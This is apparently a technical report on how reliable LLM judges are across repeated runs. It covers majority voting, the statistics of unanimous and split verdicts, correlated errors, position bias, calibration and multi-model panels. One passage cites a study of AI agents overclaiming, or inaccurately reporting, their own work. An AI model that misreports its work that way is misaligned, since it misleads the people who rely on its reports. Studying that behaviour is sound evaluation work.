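Reruns accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores, and differences between items for the rest. The share from reruns is high partly because the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little real variation to detect. The mismatch between the two formats also occurs with other judges. On the SAGE benchmark, Feng and colleagues found that scores and pairwise verdicts conflicted for every judge they tested, especially on the hard half.

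### Larger samples and newer judges

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) has a much larger sample, though at temperature zero. Four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, compared ten models' responses with fixed responses from an early GPT-4 on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. This gave 5,000 response pairs, with ten runs on each. Ayyagari measures instability as the share of pairs of runs that disagree.

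| Judge | Response pairs with a split vote | Disagreement between runs, all pairs | Disagreement between runs, split pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 4.9% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | 5.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.0% | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 34.0% |

(For the Claude models, the first column comes from dividing the second by the third.)

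Some judges split far more often than others, but the closeness of their splits varied little. In most splits, at least two runs dissented. Among Gemini's split pairs, only 26% had a single dissenting run, and half were divided 7 to 3 or more closely.

These judges split less often than Yagubyan's did at temperature 1. The temperature must explain some of the difference, and many of the pairs were probably less evenly matched, since the fixed response came from an old model. The judges may also be less stable than the table suggests. Ayyagari always showed the fixed response first, so some of the unanimous votes may come from position bias. He also didn't disable caching, which could explain part of Haiku's near-perfect record.

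Results for other recent judges are similar. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how honestly AI agents report their work, Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 agent reports eight times each. The eight verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the reports, and a single run matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The 69 divided reports therefore averaged about two dissenting votes. The task was to classify single reports, with no pair of responses whose order could be swapped, so these figures may not apply to pairwise judgments.

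Norman and colleagues did use pairs. At temperature zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro's test–retest reliability was 0.977 on MT-Bench and 0.978 on JudgeBench, while the average for 16 judges fell from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had already found high stability at temperature zero, including in small models. Agreement over five runs was at least 95.5% for all 12 of its judges, and some small models were steadier than GPT-4o.

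### How little a short unanimous run proves

Let p be the judge's true vote share for A, meaning the share A would win in an extremely long series. If the runs are independent and there are no ties, the chance that N runs are unanimous is

p^N + (1 − p)^N.

| True vote share of the leading response | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
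| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |

If a judge picks B in 20% of runs on average, five runs will still be unanimous about a third of the time. If it picks one response in 60% of runs, unanimous votes are much rarer, but about one in nine of them goes to the response that would lose a longer vote.

We can apply the formula to Yagubyan's data by treating each pair's 50-run result as the true share. For GPT-4o-mini, five runs per pair would have produced 18 or 19 unanimous votes on average, and ten runs about 16, although only 11 pairs stayed unanimous over all 50 runs. Most of the splits missed by ten runs would have been on pairs with a flip rate of 6% or less, where missing the split does little harm.

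A confidence interval is another way to express the same uncertainty. When all N runs agree, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, extends from N / (N + 3.84) to 1.

| Vote | 95% Wilson interval for the true vote share |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 57% to 100% |
| 10 to 0 | 72% to 100% |
| 20 to 0 | 84% to 100% |
| 7 to 3 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 to 6 | 48% to 85% |

The Wilson interval is an approximation, and the more cautious exact method gives 48% to 100% after a 5 to 0 vote and 83% to 100% after 20 to 0. So a 5 to 0 vote does not quite rule out a judge choosing at random, and neither does 14 to 6. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs but notes that five runs leave the result for any single pair very uncertain.

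All these intervals describe the judge's own voting, not the chance that the winner is the better response.

### How many runs a majority needs

The exact vote share matters less if the developer needs only a winner. Yagubyan drew random samples from each pair's 50 runs and checked how often the sample's majority verdict matched that of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time, 3 runs about 90%, 11 about 95% and 20 about 97%.

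The number of runs needed varies widely around the average of 11. On the 14 pairs with an average flip rate below 10%, 3 runs were enough for a 95% match. On the other 15 pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs fell short of 95%. (The abstract gives 15 runs alongside a 95% target, but the results table shows that 15 is the number for 90%.) The reference verdict is also unreliable on the closest pairs. If a 27 to 23 vote reflects the judge's true rate of choosing each response, a fresh set of 50 runs would give the other response the majority about a quarter of the time.

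Yagubyan bases a minimum of ten runs at temperature zero on this curve, although the curve comes from runs at temperature 1.

Extra runs reduce uncertainty about the judge's usual verdict, but they do not make the judge more consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, for example, Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to five runs instead of three on a summarisation task and found no significant change in the judge's agreement with itself.

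### Why a vote near one half cannot be settled

The number of runs needed depends on the gap, Δ, between the two responses' true vote shares. For example, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give Δ = 0.2. When the shares are close, a majority vote has a 95% probability of picking the response with the larger true share after roughly 2.7 / Δ² runs, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

| True vote share of the leading response | Runs for a 95% chance that it wins the vote |
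|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.7 | about 15 |
| 0.6 | about 65 |
| 0.55 | about 270 |
| 0.51 | about 6,800 |

If the judge picks each response with probability exactly 0.5, there is no majority verdict to find, and an odd number of runs will produce a winner by chance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that no stopping rule can avoid the problem. With two possible answers, any rule that certifies the majority needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to 1 / Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two answers' probabilities.

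A developer who paid for 6,800 runs would learn only that this judge, with this instruction and temperature, picks A about 51% of the time. A small change in the instruction's wording could easily reverse that majority. More runs of the same judge also won't show whether such a close vote means that the responses are about equally good.

### Spending the runs where they help

The simplest way to save calls is to stop once the result cannot change. If a developer plans 11 runs and the first six all name A, B can no longer win. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) extends this idea to votes with many possible answers and shows that stopping this way never changes the winner. The developer should record the tally as 6 to 0 rather than 11 to 0, because the five skipped runs might have included votes for B.

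A more flexible rule is to start with a few runs on every pair and add more only where the votes split. The version below builds on ten runs per pair, with half the runs at each stage using each order of the two responses.

| Total runs so far | Stop if the leading response has | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 9 votes | run 10 more |
| 20 | at least 16 votes | run 20 more |
| 40 | at least 28 votes | stop and record the pair as unsettled |

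Checking the votes several times raises the risk of declaring a winner by chance, so the thresholds have to be strict. A judge with no preference passes the first check 2.1% of the time, the second 1.2% and the third 1.7%, so the total risk of declaring a winner is at most 5%. The strict thresholds also leave many weak preferences unsettled. When the true share of votes for one response is 0.6, at least three-quarters of pairs will reach 40 runs without a winner.

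Position bias should also be an exception. If the first five runs in one order all favour A and the five in the other order all favour B, the developer can stop immediately.

For 500 pairs of which 150 continue past the first stage, the rule takes at most 9,500 calls, compared with 20,000 for 40 runs on every pair. Because the rule stops when a vote happens to look lopsided, the recorded vote shares will be slightly too extreme. Using the same number of runs on every pair avoids this bias.

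Liu and colleagues tested a similar rule that can stop early, take a majority vote or abstain. The votes were a small model's answers to mathematics problems, so the task only resembles judging. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the version without a formal guarantee used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question, but it abstained on 18.8% of the questions. The guaranteed version could not reach a decision within the 16 samples available, even though the questions were fairly easy.

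Other methods divide a fixed budget of calls unevenly among items. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving the next call to the item whose estimate is most uncertain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested adaptive allocation on 100 prompt-response items that two judges scored from 1 to 5. Adaptive allocation matched the final accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% less budget, although the experiment simulated the calls from the judges' score probabilities. With a less suitable statistical model, the same approach produced 90% intervals that contained the true value only 13% to 23% of the time.

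These methods suit a developer who wants to estimate scores or vote shares. If the developer wants to name winners instead, the methods need a cap on the runs per pair, because the most uncertain pairs are often those with a vote share near one half. Without a cap, much of the total number of runs would go to pairs that more runs cannot settle.

When the aim is to rank models, adding prompts may be better than adding runs. Ayyagari found that even if each judge had been perfectly repeatable, the limited number of Arena-Hard prompts would have left 5 to 7 of the 9 neighbouring ranks statistically indistinguishable. Variation between runs made at most one more indistinguishable.

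## How often one judge's unanimous and split verdicts are right

When a judge votes 5 to 0 for response A, the chance that A is the better response depends on how the judge's errors are distributed across pairs. A developer needs reference labels to find out that distribution, and can't get the chance from a confidence interval for the vote share.

### If every run is equally likely to be right

The simplest assumption is that each run names the better response with the same probability p, independently of the other runs, and that there are no ties. Suppose the judge votes 3 to 2 for A, and that before the vote A and B were equally likely to be better. If A is better, three runs were right and two were wrong, which has a probability proportional to p³(1 − p)². If B is better, the probability is proportional to p²(1 − p)³. Most of the factors cancel, and the chance that A is better comes out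 as simply p. For a vote with margin d, the same calculation gives

P(majority is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d).

| Margin | Example | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 2 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 to 6 | 69.2% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 77.1% | 92.7% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 88.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

A 3 to 2 verdict is no more likely to be right than the verdict of a single run, because the two dissenting runs cancel two of the others. The formula depends only on the difference between the two vote counts, so an 8 to 6 verdict is exactly as likely to be right as a 2 to 0 verdict.

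Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use this model to study what people see when they consult several AI advisers, or the same one repeatedly. With p = 0.7 and 14 runs, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. When the vote is 8 to 6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time, so users are right to trust a narrow majority less.

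Under this model, splits are also normal for a very good judge. If each of 20 runs is right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but about 61% of votes have at least two runs on each side. If real judges worked like this, a developer could trust nearly every unanimous verdict and most of the split ones.

### When the judge is wrong on the same pairs every time

For a real judge, some pairs are harder than others, so p varies between pairs. On some pairs p is below one half, which means the judge usually picks the worse response.

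Suppose a developer has 100 pairs with reference labels. The judge is right in 95% of runs on 80 of the pairs. On the other 20, it is right in only 10% of runs, perhaps because the worse response is longer and the judge overrates long responses. Its average accuracy on a single run is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. The table compares the expected results of five runs per pair with the predictions of the simple model, which uses p = 0.78 for every pair.

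| Vote | Number of pairs | Majority right | Simple model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 74 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 4 to 1 | 23 | 71% | 97.8% |
| 3 to 2 | 3 | 55% | 78% |
| All votes | 100 | 80% | 92.6% |

The judge is unanimous on about 62 of the 80 easier pairs, where it is nearly always right, and on about 12 of the 20 harder pairs, where it is nearly always wrong. Of these roughly 74 unanimous verdicts, 84% are right. The other 26 or so verdicts are split, and their majorities are right 69% of the time. A unanimous verdict is still better evidence than a split one, but about one in six is wrong, compared with the one in 500 that the simple model predicts.

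The simple model also predicts that only 29 of the 100 verdicts will be unanimous. If a judge's accuracy is 78% and three-quarters of its verdicts are unanimous, p can't be the same on every pair.

Voting improves accuracy here only from 78% to 80%, and no number of runs would raise it above 80%. On the 20 harder pairs, more runs only make a wrong majority more likely.

A longer unanimous series isn't always more reliable either. Extending this example to 21 runs would raise the accuracy of unanimous verdicts from 84% to 93%, because the judge is slightly less consistent when it is wrong than when it is right. But if it picked the wrong response in 98% of runs on the harder pairs, its unanimous verdicts would be right 77% of the time after five runs and only 68% after 21, because the extra runs would turn a larger share of the correct unanimous verdicts than of the incorrect ones into split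 verdicts.

### How strongly repeated runs share their errors

The example's numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled single judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on two sets of labelled pairs, LLMBar and PandaLM. LLMBar's 419 pairs are deliberately tricky. The researchers measured the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one run's being right has no bearing on the next run on that pair, and 1 if all the runs on a pair are right or wrong together. If p̄ is the average of p across pairs, then

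ρ = (variance of p across pairs) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

In the 100-pair example, ρ is 0.1156 / 0.1716, or about 0.67. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found similar values, from 0.664 to 0.706, for judges from the MiniMax family. For the Qwen3 judges, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972, which means they were almost always right on some pairs and almost always wrong on the rest.

With correlations this high, the simple model predicts the accuracy of majority votes badly. Its typical (median) error was 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The researchers then tried a beta-binomial model, in which each pair has its own p, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters

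α = p̄s and β = (1 − p̄)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and nearly all values of p lie near 0 or 1. This model's typical errors were only 0.8 and 0.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours this model because the researchers estimated ρ from the same kind of votes it was used to predict, but the improvement is too large for that to matter much.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs out of 419. Because this judge is right less than half the time on LLMBar, the beta-binomial model implies that more than half of its unanimous verdicts there would be wrong.

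### Voting that entrenches errors

The clearest measurement of repeated voting on items that a judge usually gets wrong comes from a related task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,458 yes-or-no checks. In each check, a judge reads a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work and decides whether it satisfies one written requirement, which the paper calls a rubric. The judge sees one response rather than a pair, so there is no order to swap.

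The researchers ran six judges nine times each, at a temperature of 1, on a fifth of the benchmark. For one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, they then divided the coding rubrics into the 80.2% it got right in most of the nine runs and the 19.8% it got wrong in most of them. The table shows its accuracy on the second group.

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 19.8% of rubrics | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

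Accuracy at nine votes has to be zero, because the same nine runs determined which rubrics went into the group. The 10.5% accuracy for a single vote is more informative. If the group had been mostly close calls that happened to go 5 to 4 for the wrong answer, single-vote accuracy would have been near 44%. Most of these rubrics must instead have had eight or nine wrong votes.

The effect on the overall score varied by judge. On the coding rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. That loss may come from only a handful of items, because the score gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied rubrics, and a fifth of the coding data contains only about 29 unsatisfied ones. The other five judges gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points with nine votes, and most of the gain came from the first three to five. On research reports, where the judges made fewer mistakes,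 no judge gained more than 1.2 points.

Peng and colleagues give examples of errors that would easily recur if the judge ran again. One rubric required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and the judge passed it because the user had written in English. The judge had replaced the rubric's rule with a more familiar one.

Some of the judge's consistent "errors" could also be mistakes in the reference labels. The two groups of human annotators initially disagreed on almost 10% of rubrics across the benchmark, although the researchers rechecked every disagreement. A unanimous verdict against the label is a good reason to recheck the label.

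### Verdicts that hold in both orders

A judge that compares two responses once in each order, with no ties allowed, either picks the same response both times or picks a different one each time, in which case one verdict is right and the other is wrong. Every judge's accuracy on inconsistent pairs is therefore exactly 50%, and a benchmark can only measure how accurate the consistent verdicts are.

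*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts needed to calculate how often GPT-4.1's unanimous and split verdicts are right on two benchmarks, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. Each item has an image, a question, two written answers and a label marking the better answer.

| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,247 | 1,000 |
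| Same verdict in both orders | 999 | 863 |
| Of these, right | 659 (66.0%) | 746 (86.4%) |
| Opposite verdicts | 248 | 137 |
| Accuracy of one call in a random order | 62.9% | 80.8% |

Consistent verdicts were more accurate than single calls, but only by 3 percentage points on VL-RewardBench and 6 on Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the judge picked the wrong answer in both orders on 340 pairs, more than a quarter of the total. With one call per pair, about 73% of the errors on VL-RewardBench and about 63% on Multimodal RewardBench would have been on consistent pairs. Discarding every inconsistent verdict would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

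Jwa and colleagues also tried taking the majority verdict from five runs at a temperature of 0.7, but this made little difference. Accuracy went from 62.9% to 62.7% on VL-RewardBench and from 80.8% to 82.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. The majority verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped were right about 66% and 86% of the time, almost exactly as often as the consistent verdicts from single calls.

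*Rehearse* (2026) provides text-only evidence. Its judges predicted which of two proposed changes to a machine learning experiment would work, and the reference labels came from running the experiments. When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right 79.5% of the time, averaged over three judge models. Counting only these consistent verdicts also reduced the spread in results between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points.

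Many papers report a stricter measure that doesn't distinguish split verdicts from wrong ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines "consistent accuracy" as the share of all pairs on which the judge is right in both orders. On this measure, GPT-4.1 scores 52.8% on VL-RewardBench (659 of 1,247 pairs). That is well above chance, because a judge that chose at random in each order would score 25%. A judge that always picked the first response would score 0%. The remaining 47.2% of pairs is made up of 19.9% on which GPT-4.1 was inconsistent and 27.3% on which it was consistently wrong. These two groups need different handling, because a developer can detect the inconsistent pairs without any labels.

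### Up to twenty votes on real A/B tests

Two calls per pair cannot show whether accuracy rises with the vote margin. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this with 16 to 20 votes per pair. Each pair consisted of screenshots of the original and new versions of a web page. A company had already compared the two versions in an A/B test, which shows each version to different visitors and counts how many buy or sign up. The judge had to predict which version had won.

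The paper's "panel" consists of repeated calls to one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with the screenshots shown in both orders. The paper defines the margin as the difference between the two vote counts divided by their total. The judge abstains when the margin is below a chosen threshold. With 20 votes, a threshold of 0.6 requires a split of at least 16 to 4.

The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the recorded winners, with 95% intervals in brackets. Of the 330 tests, 150 had a statistically significant winner. In most of the others, the difference between the versions was small enough that chance could easily have decided the recorded winner.

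| Minimum margin | Tests with a verdict | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 (0.034 to 0.245) | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 (0.112 to 0.470) | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 (0.080 to 0.504) | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| 1.0 (unanimous) | 25% | 0.268 (0.011 to 0.515) | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

Dropping the closest half of the votes roughly doubled kappa, but larger margins showed no sign of helping further. On the significant tests, unanimous verdicts had a lower kappa than the group that included votes as close as 16 to 4, although the intervals are far too wide to establish a real decline. The 0.6 threshold had the best result of the four on those tests, but it probably looks better than it is because it was chosen after the results were known.

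Dooskin then committed to counting only unanimous verdicts before running a confirmation on 109 further tests. The judge was unanimous on 33 (30%), close to the expected share. Kappa was −0.100, with an interval from −0.200 to 0.

The judge was right on 25 of the 33 tests (75.8%), but always picking the new version would have been right on 31 (93.9%). The judge picked the original six times and was wrong each time, and it picked the new version in both tests that the original had won. Under the simple model, a judge that is right in only 55% of runs would be right on 98% of its 20-to-0 votes.

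The paper fairly calls the confirmation inconclusive. Testing the earlier result properly would have taken about 140 unanimous verdicts. The 109 tests were also not entirely new, since an earlier experiment had already run the judge on about 103 of them in a different configuration.

On all 31 tests where the judge was unanimous in both the earlier experiment and the confirmation, it gave the same verdict both times. In one of its mistakes, it voted 36 to 0 across the two experiments for an interactive sign-up process that had lost to a plain one. This is an example of what Norman and colleagues call reliability without validity.

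Dooskin also estimates that 16 votes contain only about two independent votes' worth of information. The usual formula is

n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gives 1.9 to 2.6 for the measured correlations of 0.34 to 0.51. Here ρ is the correlation between the votes themselves, not between errors, so a low n_eff isn't a defect in itself. A perfect judge would vote the same way every time and have an n_eff of 1. The estimate shows that most of the later votes repeat the earlier ones, which fits another of the paper's results. Nine votes drawn at random from the full set, with the same 0.6 threshold, gave a kappa of 0.264 and a verdict on 46% of tests, nearly matching the full set at about half the cost.

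This is a company's paper about its own product, though it reports the failed confirmation prominently. The task is also unusually hard. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests did no better than chance on 50 of these tests, with a kappa of −0.03. A judge comparing two written answers can read everything that determines which one is better, so its unanimous verdicts should usually be more reliable than the ones in this paper.

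### Calibration of vote share

Eight votes out of 10 for A mean an 80% chance that A is better only if the judge's vote shares are calibrated. For a calibrated judge, the majority is right on about 80% of the pairs with an 8 to 2 vote, about 60% of those with a 6 to 4 vote, and so on.

The standard summary is the expected calibration error. As Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) set out in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, it sorts the items into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

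ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of items in group m and n is the total. In the 100-pair example, the confidence is the majority's vote share, so it is 1.0 for 5 to 0, 0.8 for 4 to 1 and 0.6 for 3 to 2. The accuracies are 0.84, 0.71 and 0.55, and the ECE is about 0.14. The judge is overconfident in all three groups.

If the simple model held with p = 0.78, the vote share would instead be underconfident. A 4 to 1 verdict would have a vote share of 0.8 but be right 97.8% of the time, because voters who make mistakes independently are unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer. Singer and colleagues found this underconfidence on average across 39 datasets in which different people labelled the same items.

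Eleven language models also labeled 800 pairs of short texts by whether the first text implied the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the majority's vote share was 1.5%, compared with 16.9% for the human labels on the same items. The models may have shared enough errors to cancel most of the underconfidence. Repeated runs of one judge usually share even more errors, so their vote share is more likely to be overconfident. A correction that works for a human crowd could make that overconfidence worse.

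Temperature scaling is a common correction. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the temperature at which the judge runs. For a vote share v, it computes

v′ = v^(1/T) / (v^(1/T) + (1 − v)^(1/T))

and chooses the T that best fits a labelled sample. In the 100-pair example, T ≈ 1.5 would lower a share of 0.8 to the correct 0.71. But a share of 1 stays at 1 whatever T is, because zero votes raised to any positive power is still zero. The method cannot correct unanimous verdicts, which are the ones that most need it. For five or ten runs, it is simpler and better to record how often the majority was right at each tally.

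If a judge answers with a single letter and no explanation, the probability it assigns to the letter A is the share of runs that would name A at a temperature of 1, so one run is enough to estimate that share. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared these token probabilities with outcomes on 490 pairs. In the group where the probability of A averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time. Probabilities that the judge was asked to state in words were closer to the outcomes. In the top group, the stated probability averaged 0.88 and A won 76% of the time. Across all the groups, the average gap between the probability and A's win rate was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities.

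A badly calibrated vote share may still rank more reliable verdicts above less reliable ones. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, but with panels of different models rather than one model judging repeatedly. On LLMBar, a wrong majority had a more divided vote than a right one only 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Checking the vote share on a labelled sample

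A developer can measure these accuracies on a labelled sample of their own pairs. The sample should be drawn at random from the pairs the judge will compare in deployment, because a judge whose unanimous verdicts are 95% accurate on easy pairs may be much less accurate on hard ones. The developer runs the judge on each pair with the same instruction, temperature, response orders and number of runs as in deployment, then groups the pairs by tally and computes how often the majority verdict is right in each group. If deployment uses a rule that stops early, the test must use it too.

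The better response should also be A on about half the pairs. Otherwise, as in the A/B tests, a judge can look accurate by usually naming the more common winner.

The sample needs to be larger than a developer might expect. The table shows the 95% Wilson intervals for the accuracies in the 100-pair example and for the same judge with 500 labelled pairs.

| Labelled pairs | Unanimous verdicts right | Split verdicts right |
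|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% (74% to 90%) | 69% (50% to 84%) |
| 500 | 84% (80% to 87%) | 69% (61% to 77%) |

With 100 labels, the developer could not be sure that unanimous verdicts were more accurate than split ones. With 500, the difference would be clear, but only about 17 pairs would have a 3 to 2 vote, too few to estimate the accuracy of those verdicts separately.

A developer can also use the labelled sample to set a confidence threshold for accepting verdicts, as *SCOPE* (2026) does for pairwise judges. The developer chooses a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts, and the method uses the labelled pairs to find how confident the judge must be to stay within it. *SCOPE* measures confidence by combining the judge's preference probabilities from one call in each response order, but the same idea works with vote shares. The error limit is guaranteed only if the labelled and new pairs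 come from the same source, so the guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

A suitable threshold may not exist. In the 100-pair example, a developer who wanted an error rate below 10% could not get it by raising the threshold, because even the unanimous verdicts are wrong 16% of the time.

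## What agreement among different judge models adds

A panel of different models may catch mistakes that one judge would repeat in every run. If one response is better and two models disagree about which, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer knows to look more closely at that pair. But the panel only helps if the models make their mistakes on different pairs.

Suppose three judges each compare the same 100 pairs. Each judge gives the same verdicts every time it is rerun and picks the worse response on 20 pairs, so each is 80% accurate. How much the panel adds depends on how often the judges err on the same pairs.

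| Where the errors fall | Unanimous pairs | Unanimous verdicts right | Majority verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 60 different pairs | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Independently, at random | about 52 | 98% | 90% |
| On the same 20 pairs | 100 | 80% | 80% |

When three judge models all make their errors on the same pairs, the second and third judges add no information. The panel is always unanimous, and a developer who counted its verdict as three separate confirmations would overestimate the verdict's reliability.

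### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges share their errors. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was language inference, which resembles judging but does not involve comparing two responses. In its usual form, a model reads two short texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had labels from a hundred people, and the majority label served as the reference.

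Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. If r is the average correlation, the formula Dooskin used gives k judges an effective number of votes of n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r). The average of k correlated votes varies as much as the average of n_eff independent ones. n_eff is k if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they always coincide. On the first dataset, MNLI, r was 0.391, so the nine judges had an n_eff of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. Because r measures shared errors here instead of shared votes, a low n_eff is a real weakness.

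All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. The table breaks this down by vote, leaving out 111 items on which the votes were spread over all three answers. The last column comes from a simulation in which the judges vote independently but keep their measured error rates, which vary with item difficulty.

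| Vote | Items | Majority right | If votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

The panel was wrong on 29 items where it was unanimous, about one in eleven, whereas a unanimous panel would almost never be wrong if the votes were independent. A single dissenting judge also mattered much more than the assumption of independence predicts.

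The panel's disagreements were still a useful warning. Only 29 of its 280 errors, about 10%, were on unanimous items. By contrast, most of GPT-4.1's errors on VL-RewardBench were on pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a panel probably flags many errors that one judge would repeat. The drawback is that this panel disagreed on more than two-thirds of all the items.

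### The panel against its best member

Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with fixed labels. This task is much closer to a judge's usual work, and the errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.44.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
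| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. This comparison slightly favours the single judge because Kohli picked it using the same labels that measured its accuracy. A developer would also need labels to know which judge to pick. Even so, adding weaker judges can make the result worse. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI, usually by less than one percentage point.

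Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456, reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94, and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Rewording the instruction, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference. Kohli suggests that the models reason in similar ways and so reach the same wrong answers. This is one experiment on a classification task, so it is only a weak reason to stop asking for explanations, but a developer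 shouldn't assume that reasoning makes the judges more independent.

### Shared errors on clear items

A less worrying possible explanation for the shared errors is that the judges go wrong together only on ambiguous items, where the reference label is itself open to question. If 51 people choose one answer and 49 choose another, a panel that sides with the 49 is counted as wrong even though it has not made much of a mistake.

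Ambiguous labels explain part of the result. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of them were in the third of the sample where people disagreed most. On average, about 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But the judges' errors were also correlated on clear items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. Ambiguous labels also can't easily explain the high correlation on RewardBench.

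*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a second test with newer models. It compares GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Such a model might make different mistakes from a language model that reasons before it answers. Each judge rated single responses against written criteria, and human raters provided the reference labels.

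The three language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in total, 242 of the models' 252 verdicts (96.0%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so. That baseline is the rate at which each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label, so it already accounts for a judge that is generally too strict. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three vendors also repeated most of the errors.

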